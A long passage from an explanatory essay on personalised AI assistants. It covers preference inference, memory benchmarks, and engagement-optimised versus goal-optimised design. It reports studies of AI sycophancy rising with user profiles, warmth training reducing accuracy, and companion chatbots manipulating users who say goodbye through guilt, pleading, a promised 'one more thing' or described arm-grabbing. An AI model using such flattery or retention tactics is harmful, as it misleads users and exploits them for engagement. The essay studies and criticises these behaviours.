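One argument for assistance games is that they remove the incentive to mislead raters, because the assistant is rewarded only for doing what the user really wanted. It therefore has a reason to find out what that is, by asking or by watching the user. Training on ratings of single replies gives it little reason to ask, since a rater may prefer a confident answer to a question.

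For years the calculations were practical only with about ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw and colleagues applied them to Minecraft, a block-building game, where an assistant had to help build a house it had never seen, one of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. A standard reinforcement learning method failed because most of the assistant's early guesses were wrong and reduced its reward, so it learned to build almost nothing. The researchers' method predicts the user's next actions and the likely rewards, then plans with those predictions. A simulated user working alone completed 71% of the house and placed or broke about 200 blocks. Together, the user and the assistant completed 80%, and the user placed or broke 158 blocks.

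The assistant also reduced the work of real players, who rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. It learned from small cues. For example, when it had built the walls too high and the player broke one block, it removed the other extra blocks.

The game assumes that the user knows her goal, as a Minecraft player does when she can see the plan of the house. Ana is still working out what she wants, so there may be no settled θ to discover. The game also assumes that the developer has given the assistant the same reward as the user. If R counts messages, the assistant will instead try to learn what makes Ana write back.

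### Learning from edits and corrections

When a user edits a draft, the assistant gets both versions and can infer what the user wanted changed. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) treats such edits as three kinds of training data: a preference for the edited text over the draft, an example to imitate, and a measure of how far the draft fell short, based on the amount of editing.

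*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (2024) measures that amount by edit distance, the smallest number of word fragments that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn the draft into the final text. The assistant tries to keep the total edit distance low over many documents. GPT-4 simulated the user, with hidden preferences that varied with the source of the document, and made no edits to drafts that met those preferences. Real users are less consistent. Ana may send an email she dislikes because it is late and the email is good enough.

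Edits take effort, which makes them better evidence than clicks. This measure also counts a correction as a burden on the user. But an edit shows what someone wants, not why. If Ana deletes every neighbourhood far from the main station, she may want a short commute, or she may be thinking of the train to her father's town. The assistant can adjust the list without knowing which, but it needs to know the reason to advise her on the job.

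### Summaries drawn from memory

A memory system takes in past conversations and produces a short text for the prompt. Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *PersonaMem-v2*, trained a model with 4 billion parameters to write one. The model reads the history in chunks and rewrites its summary after each:

new summary = f(next chunk, old summary)

The summary can't exceed 2,048 tokens (the word fragments that models read), and the model must choose what to keep before it knows what the user will ask next. Training rewards the model when its final summary leads to a reply that fits the user. On open-ended questions, the model was right 61% of the time with the summary, compared with 56% for a version trained to read the whole history, which was 16 times as long as the summary.

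Summaries also lose information. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) found that each update to a summary dropped or reworded about 14% of its lines. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, 83% of the facts survived in some form. Doubling the limit raised this to 91% but improved the assistant's replies only slightly. In 22% of the failures with such summaries, the system had not stored or retrieved the information it needed. Even with the full history in the prompt, about 410,000 tokens per request, models overlooked evidence in the middle.

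### How well models infer and follow preferences

In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?*, Zhao, Hong and colleagues (early 2025) introduced PrefEval, a test built from 1,000 pairs of a preference and a later question. Each preference is expressed in three ways. They chose questions where a generic answer would probably go against the preference. For example, a user who dislikes jazz asks what to do in New Orleans. When ten turns of unrelated conversation separated the preference from the question, most models respected the preference less than 10% of the time.

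A one-sentence reminder to consider the user's preferences made a large difference. These are the results for restaurant recommendations while travelling:

| Model | 10 turns | 10 turns, with reminder | 300 turns | 300 turns, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% | 2% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 91% | 9% | 5% |
| o1-preview | 50% | 98% | 14% | 98% |

After ten turns, the models could often find the preference but did not use it without a reminder. After 300 turns, only o1-preview could still find it reliably. These models are now old, and current products put stored preferences in the prompt, which works rather like the reminder.

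PrefEval mostly tests whether a model acts on a preference, while PersonaMem, introduced in *Know Me, Respond to Me* (Jiang, Hao and colleagues, 2025), tests whether it can follow changes in preferences over time. The benchmark simulates conversations with 20 invented users over as many as 60 sessions, and models must pick which of four replies fits the user's present situation. The best of 15 models scored about 52%, against 25% for guessing. On average, the models identified the reason for a past change in preference 72% of the time but the user's latest preference only 43% of the time. Scores ranged from 20% to 54% when models had to apply earlier information about the user to a new kind of task. An assistant could thus remember why Ana gave up a long commute two years ago and still recommend a suburb an hour away.

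The second version of the test, PersonaMem-v2, has 1,000 invented users who mostly reveal their preferences in passing, for example by asking for help with an email that mentions what they eat. OpenAI's models, including GPT-5, scored between 37% and 48%. Removing irrelevant conversations, which cut the history to a quarter of its length, did not significantly improve their scores, so the models had more difficulty interpreting the hints than finding them.

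PersonaMem-v3, from August 2026, spreads the evidence over social media, a chatbot, a companion character and a calendar. The best system, Claude Opus 4.8 with tools for searching the files, scored 53.7%. Each of the three versions set different and mostly harder tasks, so scores near 50% in all of them don't show that models have stopped improving. No system scored above 13% on one of the new tasks, which was to notice without prompting that the user was about to make a mistake, such as looking up a train to Newark when the calendar showed a flight from New York's JFK airport.

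Part of this benchmark measures engagement. Jiang and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to expand patterns from more than a million records of what people had liked, watched or skipped on Meta's platforms into 200 detailed user profiles. In the feed task, the correct answer is the post the user went on to engage with, so a system could score perfectly by predicting what a person can't resist. *SocialPersona* (2026), which uses social media data from real people, also relies on revealed preferences.

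Two other benchmarks test narrower skills. *PersonaFeedback* (2025) gives the model a finished profile, so the model doesn't have to infer one, and tests whether it can use the profile without neglecting the quality of the answer. *Learning What to Share and What to Personalize* (2026) describes PERMA, which adds noise to conversations to imitate people's erratic behaviour and tests whether the profile stays accurate. These benchmarks all deal mainly with tastes and facts, for which researchers can write an answer key, and none of them tests whether a system has found the goal behind a serious decision.

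### Errors in user profiles

Profiles often don't record that a user's goal has ended. PersonaMem-v3 includes questions asked after a short-term interest, such as planning a cruise or shipping a car, has ended. With a written summary as its memory, GPT-5.5 still relied on the old interest in about 26% of cases. With Mem0, a commercial memory product that retrieves stored facts similar to the question, it did so in 51%. A stored fact can match the topic of a question but be out of date. If Ana turns the job down, a system like this may keep offering her flats in the other city.

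A profile can also attribute someone else's wishes to the user. If Ana pastes in a message from her partner, who hates the new city, the assistant may record that Ana hates it. In PersonaMem-v2, models were right about users' own preferences 42% of the time, but only about 18% of the time when they had to tell other people's preferences from the user's. The 18% figure is imprecise. Models may also make up facts about the user. On PersonaMem-v3 tasks that required a personal fact the user had never shared, systems scored between 47% and 89%.

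Models use stereotypes to fill gaps in their evidence about a user. Across the models tested on PersonaMem-v2, all of which had conversations to learn from, accuracy was 49% for preferences that fitted a stereotype of the user, 42% for neutral ones and 33% for those that went against it. An assistant that knows Ana's age and sex might assume that she will soon want children and weight parental leave heavily when comparing the two jobs. She would see only a sensible-looking analysis, and if she didn't object, the assistant might take her silence as confirmation.

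An assistant can also store a passing impulse as if it were a lasting goal. After Ana asked whether she was mad to leave, the assistant estimated a probability of 0.53 that she wanted reassurance. That may have been right on Wednesday evening, but if the assistant saves the figure and starts from it on Friday morning, it will reassure her on the day she needs to decide.

Jiang and colleagues guarded against this when they built the users for PersonaMem-v3. Each explicit action that supported a preference, such as a like, counted as one point, and each implicit one, such as lingering on a post, counted as half a point. A lasting preference needed 20 points if the evidence was explicit or 50 if it was implicit, while a short-term aim needed only 3. A rule like this prevents one bad evening from being recorded as a lasting preference of Ana's, but it does not separate habits from goals. If she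 read about neighbourhoods every night for a month to avoid deciding, the habit would easily pass the threshold, while her father's illness, which she might mention once, would never reach it.

### When an inferred goal may override a stated one

Tom, a hypothetical student, wants to learn statistics but asks the assistant every evening for the answers to his exercises. If he told the assistant at the start of term that he wanted to learn, he had evenings like this in mind, so offering him a hint instead of the answers doesn't override his wishes. The case is harder if he never said so and the assistant infers his goal from a remark about an exam.

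Let p be the probability that Tom wants to learn. The values below are again invented.

| Reply | If he wants to learn | If he wants only the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Answer with the reasoning | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Hint without the answer | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Adding the reasoning is better than giving the answer alone when p is above 0.2, and withholding the answer is best only when p is above 0.7. Between those values, the assistant should still do what the user asked, but let the inferred goal change how it answers.

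Even at 0.95, the calculation leaves out Tom's right to decide how to spend his evening. A correct guess about what he wants doesn't give the assistant that right. So it should withhold the answer only if it tells him what it has assumed, he can overrule it with one message, and the delay does him little harm. If he writes back that he has to hand the work in tonight, the assistant should give him the answer.

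A tired student will sometimes overrule the assistant, but the inferred goal is still useful because the assistant can ask him about it at a better moment. On Saturday morning, for example, it could ask whether he would like hints first on weekday evenings. If he agrees, learning becomes a stated goal, and the assistant has good grounds to be more insistent.

Commercial incentives are another reason to distrust such inferences. Giving hints produces more turns than giving answers, so a company that optimises for engagement gains from believing that its users want to learn, explore or talk things over. Its developers should check whether the assistant acts as readily on inferred goals that end a conversation, such as Ana's wish to stop thinking about the job and go to sleep.

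### What showing users their profile changes

ChatGPT users can already read and correct their profiles. In both the 2025 and 2026 versions of their benchmark, Jiang and colleagues argue that a readable memory lets people find and fix mistakes. They did not test whether people do this, or whether the profiles become more accurate as a result.

Letting users review what the assistant has recorded about them should help most with facts. Ana would see at once that the assistant has confused her with her partner. She would find it harder to judge an entry such as "needs reassurance before big decisions". Ellis and Huang's subjects could not reliably tell whether their choices or their written instructions predicted them better, so she might well delete a true entry and keep a flattering one. Reading the entry could also change how she sees herself, much as the system's suggestions shaped some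 people's definitions in Blair and colleagues' study.

Entries that record evidence are easier to check than entries that record conclusions. Ana can confirm an entry such as "On Wednesday evening you asked whether you were mad to leave your job", and the date helps her and the assistant judge whether it still matters. If she deletes the entry, the system must also stop drawing the same conclusion from the saved conversation, or it will come back.

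Some correct inferences are unwelcome. If the assistant infers from a user's questions about trains that someone in her father's town is ill, showing her the entry reveals that it guessed something she had chosen not to mention. Hiding the entry would be worse, because the guess would still affect the advice and she couldn't remove it. If she sees the entry and confirms it, the assistant can openly take her father into account in the comparison.

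Even a complete and accurate profile would not tell Ana whether the assistant is optimised for her goals or for engagement.

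## How the objective changes what is adapted to each user

Suppose two assistants have the same accurate profile of Ana, but one is optimised for engagement and the other for her own goals. The table lists seven features that either assistant could adapt to her and what each objective would favour. It describes incentives, not the behaviour of any company's product.

| Feature | Optimised for engagement | Optimised for the user's goals |
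|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Agrees when that makes another message or visit likelier | Agrees when the evidence supports her |
| Warmth | As warm as keeps her coming back | As warm as helps her take in the answer |
| Length | Long replies if the company counts minutes, several short ones if it counts messages | Long enough to settle the question |
| Follow-up offers | Whatever she is likeliest to accept | The next step her decision needs, or nothing |
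| Use of memory | Facts that get a response from her | Facts that bear on her request |
| Unprompted messages | When she is likeliest to open the app | When something affects her decision |
| Reply to a goodbye | A reason to stay | A goodbye |

The columns overlap in practice, because an assistant that flatters too much or sends too many messages also loses users.

### Agreement and memory

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models agree more with users they have information about. For two weeks, 38 American students used a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini for their ordinary questions, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas, adapted from posts on a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Each model answered with no information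 about the user, with a student's chat history, or with a short memory profile drawn from that history. An answer counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done something wrong.

| Model | Sycophantic answers without background | Change with chat history (percentage points) | Change with memory profile (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
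| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

In three of the models, the profile raised agreement far more than the full history it summarised. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may matter more than the facts about the user. In the two models where they checked, how well the model had understood the student's personality made no significant difference to agreement. Three models also became more agreeable after unrelated conversations that contained nothing about the user. An assistant may therefore agree with Ana more once it has a profile of her, even if nothing in the profile makes her more likely to be right.

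Information about the user mattered more when the models explained political topics. Students rated how closely each explanation matched their own views. These ratings rose only when the model could infer those views from the chat history, by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale.

The researchers built the memory profiles themselves because companies don't make their memory features available for such tests, so the figures don't measure the memory in ChatGPT or Gemini. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tests Mem0, MemOS and Zep, three memory systems that developers can add to a model, and also concludes that memory may increase sycophancy. The result for GPT-5.1 suggests that the increase is avoidable.

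### Warmth and accuracy

Training an assistant to be warmer can make it less accurate, which a developer who cares about the user's goals may not expect, since warmth seems to change only how the assistant puts things. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) found this effect in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, a preprint of a study that *Nature* published in 2026. They took 1,617 real chatbot conversations, rewrote the replies in a warmer style with the same content, and fine-tuned five models on them, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. They then compared each warm model with its original on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

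The warm models gave wrong answers more often, by 7.4 percentage points on average. The preprint's abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, but the averages for the four sets of questions range from 4.9 to 8.6. The gap was 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness and 11 points when the user stated a false belief. On standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, nearly all the warm models did about as well as the originals, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed the problem.

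Ibrahim and colleagues also fine-tuned two of the models on cold versions of the same replies. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower, so the warm style, rather than fine-tuning itself, seems to have caused the errors.

This training did not reward engagement, so a company that chose warmth purely out of concern for its users could get the same loss of accuracy. But the training did not reward accuracy either, and a developer who trained for both warmth and accuracy might avoid some of the loss.

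### Wanting an assistant and liking it

Psychologists distinguish liking an experience (the pleasure it gives) from wanting it (the drive to continue or repeat it). The two usually go together, but in gambling, for example, people can keep wanting what they no longer enjoy. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tests whether this also happens with AI. The researchers came mainly from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute.

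The researchers used a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to a model's internal calculations while it processed text. Raising the list's multiplier from −1 to +1 moved Meta's Llama-3.1-70B from cold and formal to what they call relationship-seeking. At the warm end, the model joked, claimed emotions and life experiences, and signalled that it was invested in the relationship.

The researchers assigned 2,028 British adults at random to one of five settings. They also randomised whether participants discussed personal matters or politics, and whether the model had a memory of earlier sessions. Participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

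| Measure (0 to 100) | Relationship-seeking settings compared with relationship-avoiding ones |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was, first session | +11 |
| How engaging the model was, twentieth session | +4 |
| How helpful it was | no significant difference |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

Participants' sadness at the end of each week grew in all groups, and slightly faster with the relationship-seeking model. It grew mostly in the last week, when they were about to lose access. The warmer settings did not measurably improve emotional health or loneliness after the month.

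Among participants, 23% came to want the model more but like it less. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more would show this pattern. The largest group, 45%, came to both want and like the model more, which is hard to call a harm.

A company that chose between versions based on first conversations would overestimate how much people keep enjoying warmth. Rewarding return visits might not correct this, because people return to things they want even when they enjoy them less. The trial can't confirm that participants would return to the assistant, since the researchers paid them to complete the sessions and asked about their wishes instead of observing voluntary use.

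The trial also does not distinguish the effects of warmth from those of agreement. In separate tests, the same steering vector raised the model's sycophancy score from 37% at a factor of −1.5 to 89% at +1.5. The trial used a somewhat narrower range of factors.

Engagement and attachment were highest at a moderate setting, +0.5, and people reacted against the warmest one. Even a company that cared only about engagement would therefore choose a setting well below the maximum. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 was at about +0.28, so an assistant tuned to maximise attachment might seem only a little friendlier than the others.

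Memory had surprisingly little effect. Participants noticed it, and it moved their view of the model about 3 points along a 100-point scale from tool to friend, but it did not change their wellbeing or how much they liked the model. Warmth could also give the impression of memory. Among models without memory, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 13 points more personalised.

### Length, follow-up offers and unprompted messages

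An engagement objective can favour longer replies, which Chen and colleagues' participants rated higher, or a larger number of replies. Warmer replies are not necessarily longer. Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models averaged 734 characters per reply, compared with 877 for the original models. An assistant optimised for Ana's goals would adapt length to the stage of her decision. She may need a full comparison of the two contracts on Monday and only the clause that still worries her on Thursday night.

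A question at the end of a reply can finish the task or prolong it. On Thursday, "Has your partner looked for work there?" addresses the one thing still unsettled, while "Shall I compare ten more neighbourhoods?" postpones the decision. Both questions produce another message, and a developer can't tell them apart by their grammar. The second would be a good question if she had already accepted and were looking for a flat. To judge such a question, a developer has to know what the user is trying to do and what she still needs.

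An offer is also easier to assess if the assistant says what the user will get. If it offers to calculate Ana's monthly budget after the move, she can decide whether she needs that, but if it says only that it has noticed something interesting about her situation, she has to reply to find out whether it matters. When the missing information is short and clearly relevant, the assistant should include it.

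There is little direct evidence about unprompted messages. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier design research that lists notifications among the features that may encourage addictive use. An assistant optimised for engagement might write to Ana at nine in the evening, when she usually replies, to ask how she feels about moving. One optimised for her goals might write on Thursday afternoon because her employer's office closes early on Friday. To do that, the assistant must notice what matters without being prompted, which systems rarely managed in PersonaMem-v3.

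### Replies to a goodbye

The clearest experimental evidence on prolonging conversations comes from companion apps, which people use for friendship, romance or role-play. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o play the user in conversations with six such apps. After four exchanges, GPT-4o sent a farewell message such as "I think I'll log off now", and the researchers classified the replies, 200 from each app.

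The share of replies judged manipulative was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai, 13.5% on Chai and zero on Flourish, a wellness app. The paper's main figure, an average of 37%, excludes Flourish; including it lowers the average to 31%. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot, offered the user something to stay for, or described physically stopping the user.

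De Freitas and colleagues tested whether such replies work by having 1,161 American adults talk to a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes and then send a goodbye. Each person received one of six replies and could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Extra seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a calm day | 0.23 | 16 |
| Says it has "one more thing" to say | 3.60 | 98 |
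| Describes grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 |
| Complains that it got no answer | 1.46 | 55 |
| Says the user is leaving too early | 0.98 | 43 |
| Pleads that it needs the user | 0.93 | 42 |

Curiosity explained the extra messages when the chatbot had one more thing to say, and anger helped to explain them in all five manipulative conditions. Enjoyment did not explain them. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in about three quarters of them the user repeated that they wanted to leave. A company that measured engagement by counting messages would have included these.

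In a separate survey, 1,137 people each read one of these exchanges and imagined using the app. Those who read the pleading or the arm-grabbing were more inclined to stop using it than those who read a neutral reply, but those who read the promise of one more thing were not. If real users react the same way, a company that tracked retention as well as conversation length would drop the pleading and arm-grabbing and keep the promise, which prolonged conversations most.

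When Ana says good night, an assistant optimised for her goals would say good night too. If it knew that her employer expected an answer by nine the next morning, it would say so in the same message instead of announcing that it had something to tell her. It should also say goodbye only when she wants to leave, unlike the version of Meta AI that Han and colleagues trained on heart reactions.

The study told participants to say goodbye, and people who have a real reason to leave may be harder to keep in the conversation. The researchers chose companion apps over general-purpose assistants, so their figures don't show how often ChatGPT or Claude replies to a goodbye in this way.

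### Behaviour and intent

Most of the companion apps earn money from subscriptions, purchases or advertising, so their developers have a motive to keep people talking. But De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the manipulative replies result from optimisation, developers' instructions or a side effect of fine-tuning.

The differences between the apps show how hard it is to infer an app's objective from its behaviour. Chai had described choosing replies by whether the user would keep writing, yet its app had the lowest rate of manipulation among the five that showed any. Its system may have changed since 2023. Character.ai hosts millions of characters created by users, and a character may be possessive because its creator wanted it to be. Flourish's result fits its purpose as a wellness app, but one app isn't enough to establish that the purpose caused the result.

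Fixed text in an interface is better evidence of a company's intent than a model's reply. Shen and colleagues report that when users begin to delete a Character.AI account, a message warns that they will lose "the love that we shared". Someone at the company presumably wrote or approved that message for people who were trying to leave. For generated replies, the best evidence of the objective is a record of how the company trained the model and chose between versions.

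### Accounts from people who felt addicted

Shen and colleagues analysed 334 Reddit posts and comments, written between the release of ChatGPT and April 2025, in which people described their own chatbot use as addictive. The main pattern was role-play in invented worlds in 125 of them, attachment to a companion in 86, and compulsive questioning in 13. The researchers could not assign a type to the rest.

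Of the 197 entries that mentioned symptoms, 55% described chatbots dominating the person's thoughts or behaviour, and 32% described conflict with work, study or other parts of life. People blamed several of the features discussed here, including customisation, which came up in 22 role-play entries, and agreeableness, which came up in 13 companion entries. One person with low self-esteem described getting hooked on endless compliments and a false sense of love.

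These accounts can't show how common the problem is. The researchers searched for discussions of addiction and kept only self-reports, so people who use chatbots without trouble, or who stopped easily, were unlikely to appear. Without a comparison group, the posts can't show whether agreeableness caused the dependence or lonely people were drawn to agreeable chatbots. Nobody diagnosed the writers, and people may not know which features hold their attention.

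The posts do show that some people keep using a chatbot while wanting to stop, and they describe what that is like. The 13 cases of compulsive questioning matter most for an assistant like Ana's, because they involve ordinary requests for information and don't depend on romance or an invented character.

### When company is the stated goal

Karim, a hypothetical widower, tells his assistant that he wants someone to talk to in the evenings. A long conversation may serve that goal well. An assistant that answered briefly and suggested closing the app would fail him, even if it saved him time.

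De Freitas and colleagues cite their earlier research, which found that AI companions reduced loneliness, mainly because people felt heard. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people felt about 10 points more understood by the relationship-seeking model, and their mood after a conversation was 2.5 points better. The lack of improvement after a month is evidence against claims that such a model treats loneliness, though it matters less to someone who wants a pleasant evening.

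Coldness has drawbacks too. Among participants who chose to say goodbye to the model at the end of the trial, 16% of those with the coldest setting felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% at the other settings. Memory is also useful to Karim, who should not have to explain every evening who his wife was, and to Ana if she has said that her father is ill.

Even for Karim, the two objectives differ when he wants to do something else. If he mentions that he might ring his brother, an assistant optimised for engagement gains by keeping him talking, while one that serves his goal would encourage the call. The second assistant would also occasionally ask whether he still enjoys the evenings.

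### Letting users set tone and memory

Major companies offer standing instructions and memories that users can correct. Kirk and colleagues note that these companies now also let users choose between a warm, friendly tone and a professional, robotic one.

Whether users can change a model's tone by asking depends on how the developer set it. In a check of their method, Kirk and colleagues simulated users who asked mid-conversation for a different tone, such as a more tool-like one. Models given their tone by a written prompt changed by about 4 points on a ten-point scale. The model given its tone by a steering vector barely changed, though it was tested at stronger settings than those in the trial. If a company builds warmth into a model in a similar way, Ana's requests for plain answers may have little effect.

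The choice of tone can also affect accuracy. When Ibrahim and colleagues made two models warmer with a written prompt instead of fine-tuning, errors still rose, though less consistently, and by as much as 14 points when the user held a false belief. A user who picks a friendly style in the settings could therefore get less accurate answers without knowing it. A provider could test each style on the same questions and tell users about any difference in accuracy.

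The likely effect of switching memory off depends on the model. Jain and colleagues' comparison suggests that it would make Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 much less agreeable about personal dilemmas but would hardly change GPT-5.1. It would probably do little to limit dependence, because participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial grew about as attached to an AI without memory as to one with it. Jain and colleagues propose showing users which memories influenced an answer and letting them set how strongly the assistant personalises, but they have not tested either.

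Controls help least when people have to use them against their own impulses. Thirteen Reddit entries described trying to cut down or quit as helpful, and 15 described it as unhelpful. Of the 19 entries about replacing chatbots with hobbies or other outlets, 18 described it as helpful. These numbers are small and come from the same self-selected group, but they suggest that a setting Ana can reverse in a second may not help her much on Thursday night.

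A user could decide on Monday that the assistant should stop suggesting new options after Wednesday. But the assistant drops an ordinary standing instruction as soon as a later message conflicts with it, as Clark and colleagues found with GPT-5 Chat. A provider could instead let the user lock the setting until Friday and require confirmation of any change.

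## Serious advice: treating the assistant as an oracle or weighing what it says

Ana asks the assistant whether to take a job, and it says yes. How much weight that answer deserves depends partly on how the developer trained the assistant, which she can't see.

Using an assistant as an oracle means accepting its answer without checking it or weighing it against other evidence. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. The two look the same as long as the advice is right, because someone who accepts every answer also follows all the right ones.

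Someone could usually check an assistant's answer to a question about health, money or law. But much of the answer to a question about work or relationships depends on what the person values, so even a well-informed assistant can't settle it for them.

| Decision | Oracle use | Appropriate reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Health | Staying at home because the assistant called a headache harmless | Describing every symptom, asking which signs would make it urgent, and getting help if they appear |
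| Money | Moving savings into the fund it named | Checking the fees and risks in the fund's own documents |
| Law | Resigning on the notice period it gave | Reading the clause it relied on |
| Work | Accepting an offer because it said to | Using its comparison of the offers, then deciding how much salary a shorter commute is worth |
| Relationships | Sending the break-up message it wrote | Asking how the other person may see the quarrel, then deciding what to say |

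Deferring to an assistant isn't harmful in itself. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic and academic researchers, counts deference as disempowering when it leads people to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that are not their own, or act against their values. Someone who uses GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars has lost a skill but isn't disempowered in this sense.

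### What makes an assistant look like an oracle

A language model can write guesses in the same fluent prose as facts, whereas people who are guessing often hesitate. *“Cognitive surrender” leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*, a 2026 report in Ars Technica, describes experiments with 1,372 people and more than 9,500 trials, in which participants accepted faulty AI reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time. The researchers concluded that people treat fluent, confident output as authoritative and examine it less closely. In a medical experiment by Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), one participant justified a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

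A single answer also discourages checking. A web search returns pages that may contradict each other, so the reader has to choose between them. An assistant combines sources into one reply, which can hide the contradictions.

Personal details make a reply look better founded. If the assistant mentions Ana's partner and her commute, it seems to have considered her whole situation, although it may have retrieved only those two facts. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) found that 77.7% of people followed a chatbot's advice when it had information about them, compared with 73.6% when it didn't. The researchers think the advice may have suited people better, but their data can't separate that from the effect of people feeling that the chatbot knew them.

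Finally, an assistant has no visible interest in the outcome. Ana knows that the recruiter earns a fee if she moves and that her sister would like her nearby, so she can discount what they say. It is harder for her to see that the assistant's training may have rewarded agreeing with her or getting her to return. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that sycophantic advice affected people more when they thought the adviser was objective. Their participants often described sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

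People can recognise sycophancy when asked about it. In an experiment in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), raters scored chatbots designed to be sycophantic more than two standard deviations above the others. But recognising sycophancy does not necessarily make people trust the adviser less. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants judged AI advisers both more sycophantic and more trustworthy than human ones.

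### How much agreement is worth

Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that Ana is 60% sure her plan to take the job is right, and an adviser agrees with her. Bayes' rule gives the effect this should have on her confidence:

new odds = old odds × P(adviser agrees | she is right) / P(adviser agrees | she is wrong)

Her odds of being right start at 60 to 40, or 1.5. An accurate adviser, who is right 80% of the time, agrees with her in 80% of the cases where she is right and 20% of those where she is wrong. Agreement is four times as likely when she is right, so it raises her odds to 6 and should raise her confidence to about 86%. An agreeable adviser agrees in 95% of the cases where she is right and 80% of those where she is wrong. That agreement is only about 1.2 times as likely when she is right, so it should raise her confidence to 64%.

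The table shows what happens to 100 people in Ana's position, 60 of whom have the right plan.

| | Accurate adviser | Agreeable adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with a right plan | 48 | 57 |
| Agrees with a wrong plan | 8 | 32 |
| Disagrees with a right plan | 12 | 3 |
| Disagrees with a wrong plan | 32 | 8 |

The harm comes from mistaking the agreeable adviser for the accurate one. Suppose these people will resign from their jobs once they are 80% sure the move is right. The accurate adviser's agreement would justify that confidence, and 56 of them resign, 8 wrongly. If they give the agreeable adviser's agreement the same weight, 89 resign, 32 wrongly. The accurate adviser also does harm, because it talks 12 people out of a move that would have been right for them.

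The agreeable adviser objects in only 11 cases out of 100, compared with 44 for the accurate one, but an objection from either should lower Ana's confidence to the same 27%. If an assistant that nearly always supports Ana raises a doubt, she should take it seriously.

Asking again makes the mistake worse. If Ana gets agreement on three evenings and counts each answer as independent evidence from an accurate adviser, she will be 99% sure. But three agreements from the agreeable adviser justify at most 72% confidence, and less if the later answers just repeat the first.

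Published figures allow a rough estimate for real models. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and on average the models affirmed the poster's actions 51% of the time. Even if the models also affirmed every poster who was in the right, the ratio would be 1/0.51, or just under 2, and a model's agreement could raise Ana's 60% to at most about 75%. This assumes that the forum's verdicts are correct and that models respond to questions about job offers as they do to posts about quarrels.

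Personalisation can make agreement even less informative, since Jain and colleagues found that three of the five models they tested agreed with users more when given a profile of them. Ana can test this roughly by opening a new conversation with memory switched off and saying she is inclined to stay. If the assistant also supports staying, she can learn almost nothing from its support for moving.

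### What people do with the advice

Luettgau and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. They randomly assigned people either to one of eight versions of an advice chatbot that discussed a health, career or relationship problem, or to a chatbot that talked about their hobbies. The eight versions varied in whether the model had a safety-oriented prompt, whether it gave concrete steps, and whether it had information about the person. About 95% of participants answered a second survey two to three weeks later.

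In the advice groups, 75.6% of people said they had followed the chatbot's advice. Among those who had talked about hobbies with a chatbot that also offered suggestions, 59.5% said the same. People followed high-stakes advice about as often as trivial advice, and more than 60% followed it even when the steps were consequential, time-consuming or hard to reverse. Among those with the most severe problems, 62% followed the advice.

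These rates don't prove that people treated the assistant as an oracle. The researchers screened every reply before participants saw it and removed the 0.09% that might have been harmful. The trial offered little bad advice to reject, and when nearly all the advice is sensible, people who weigh it carefully will also follow most of it. It is more worrying that participants were about as ready to act on advice when a mistake would have had worse consequences. The figures are also self-reported.

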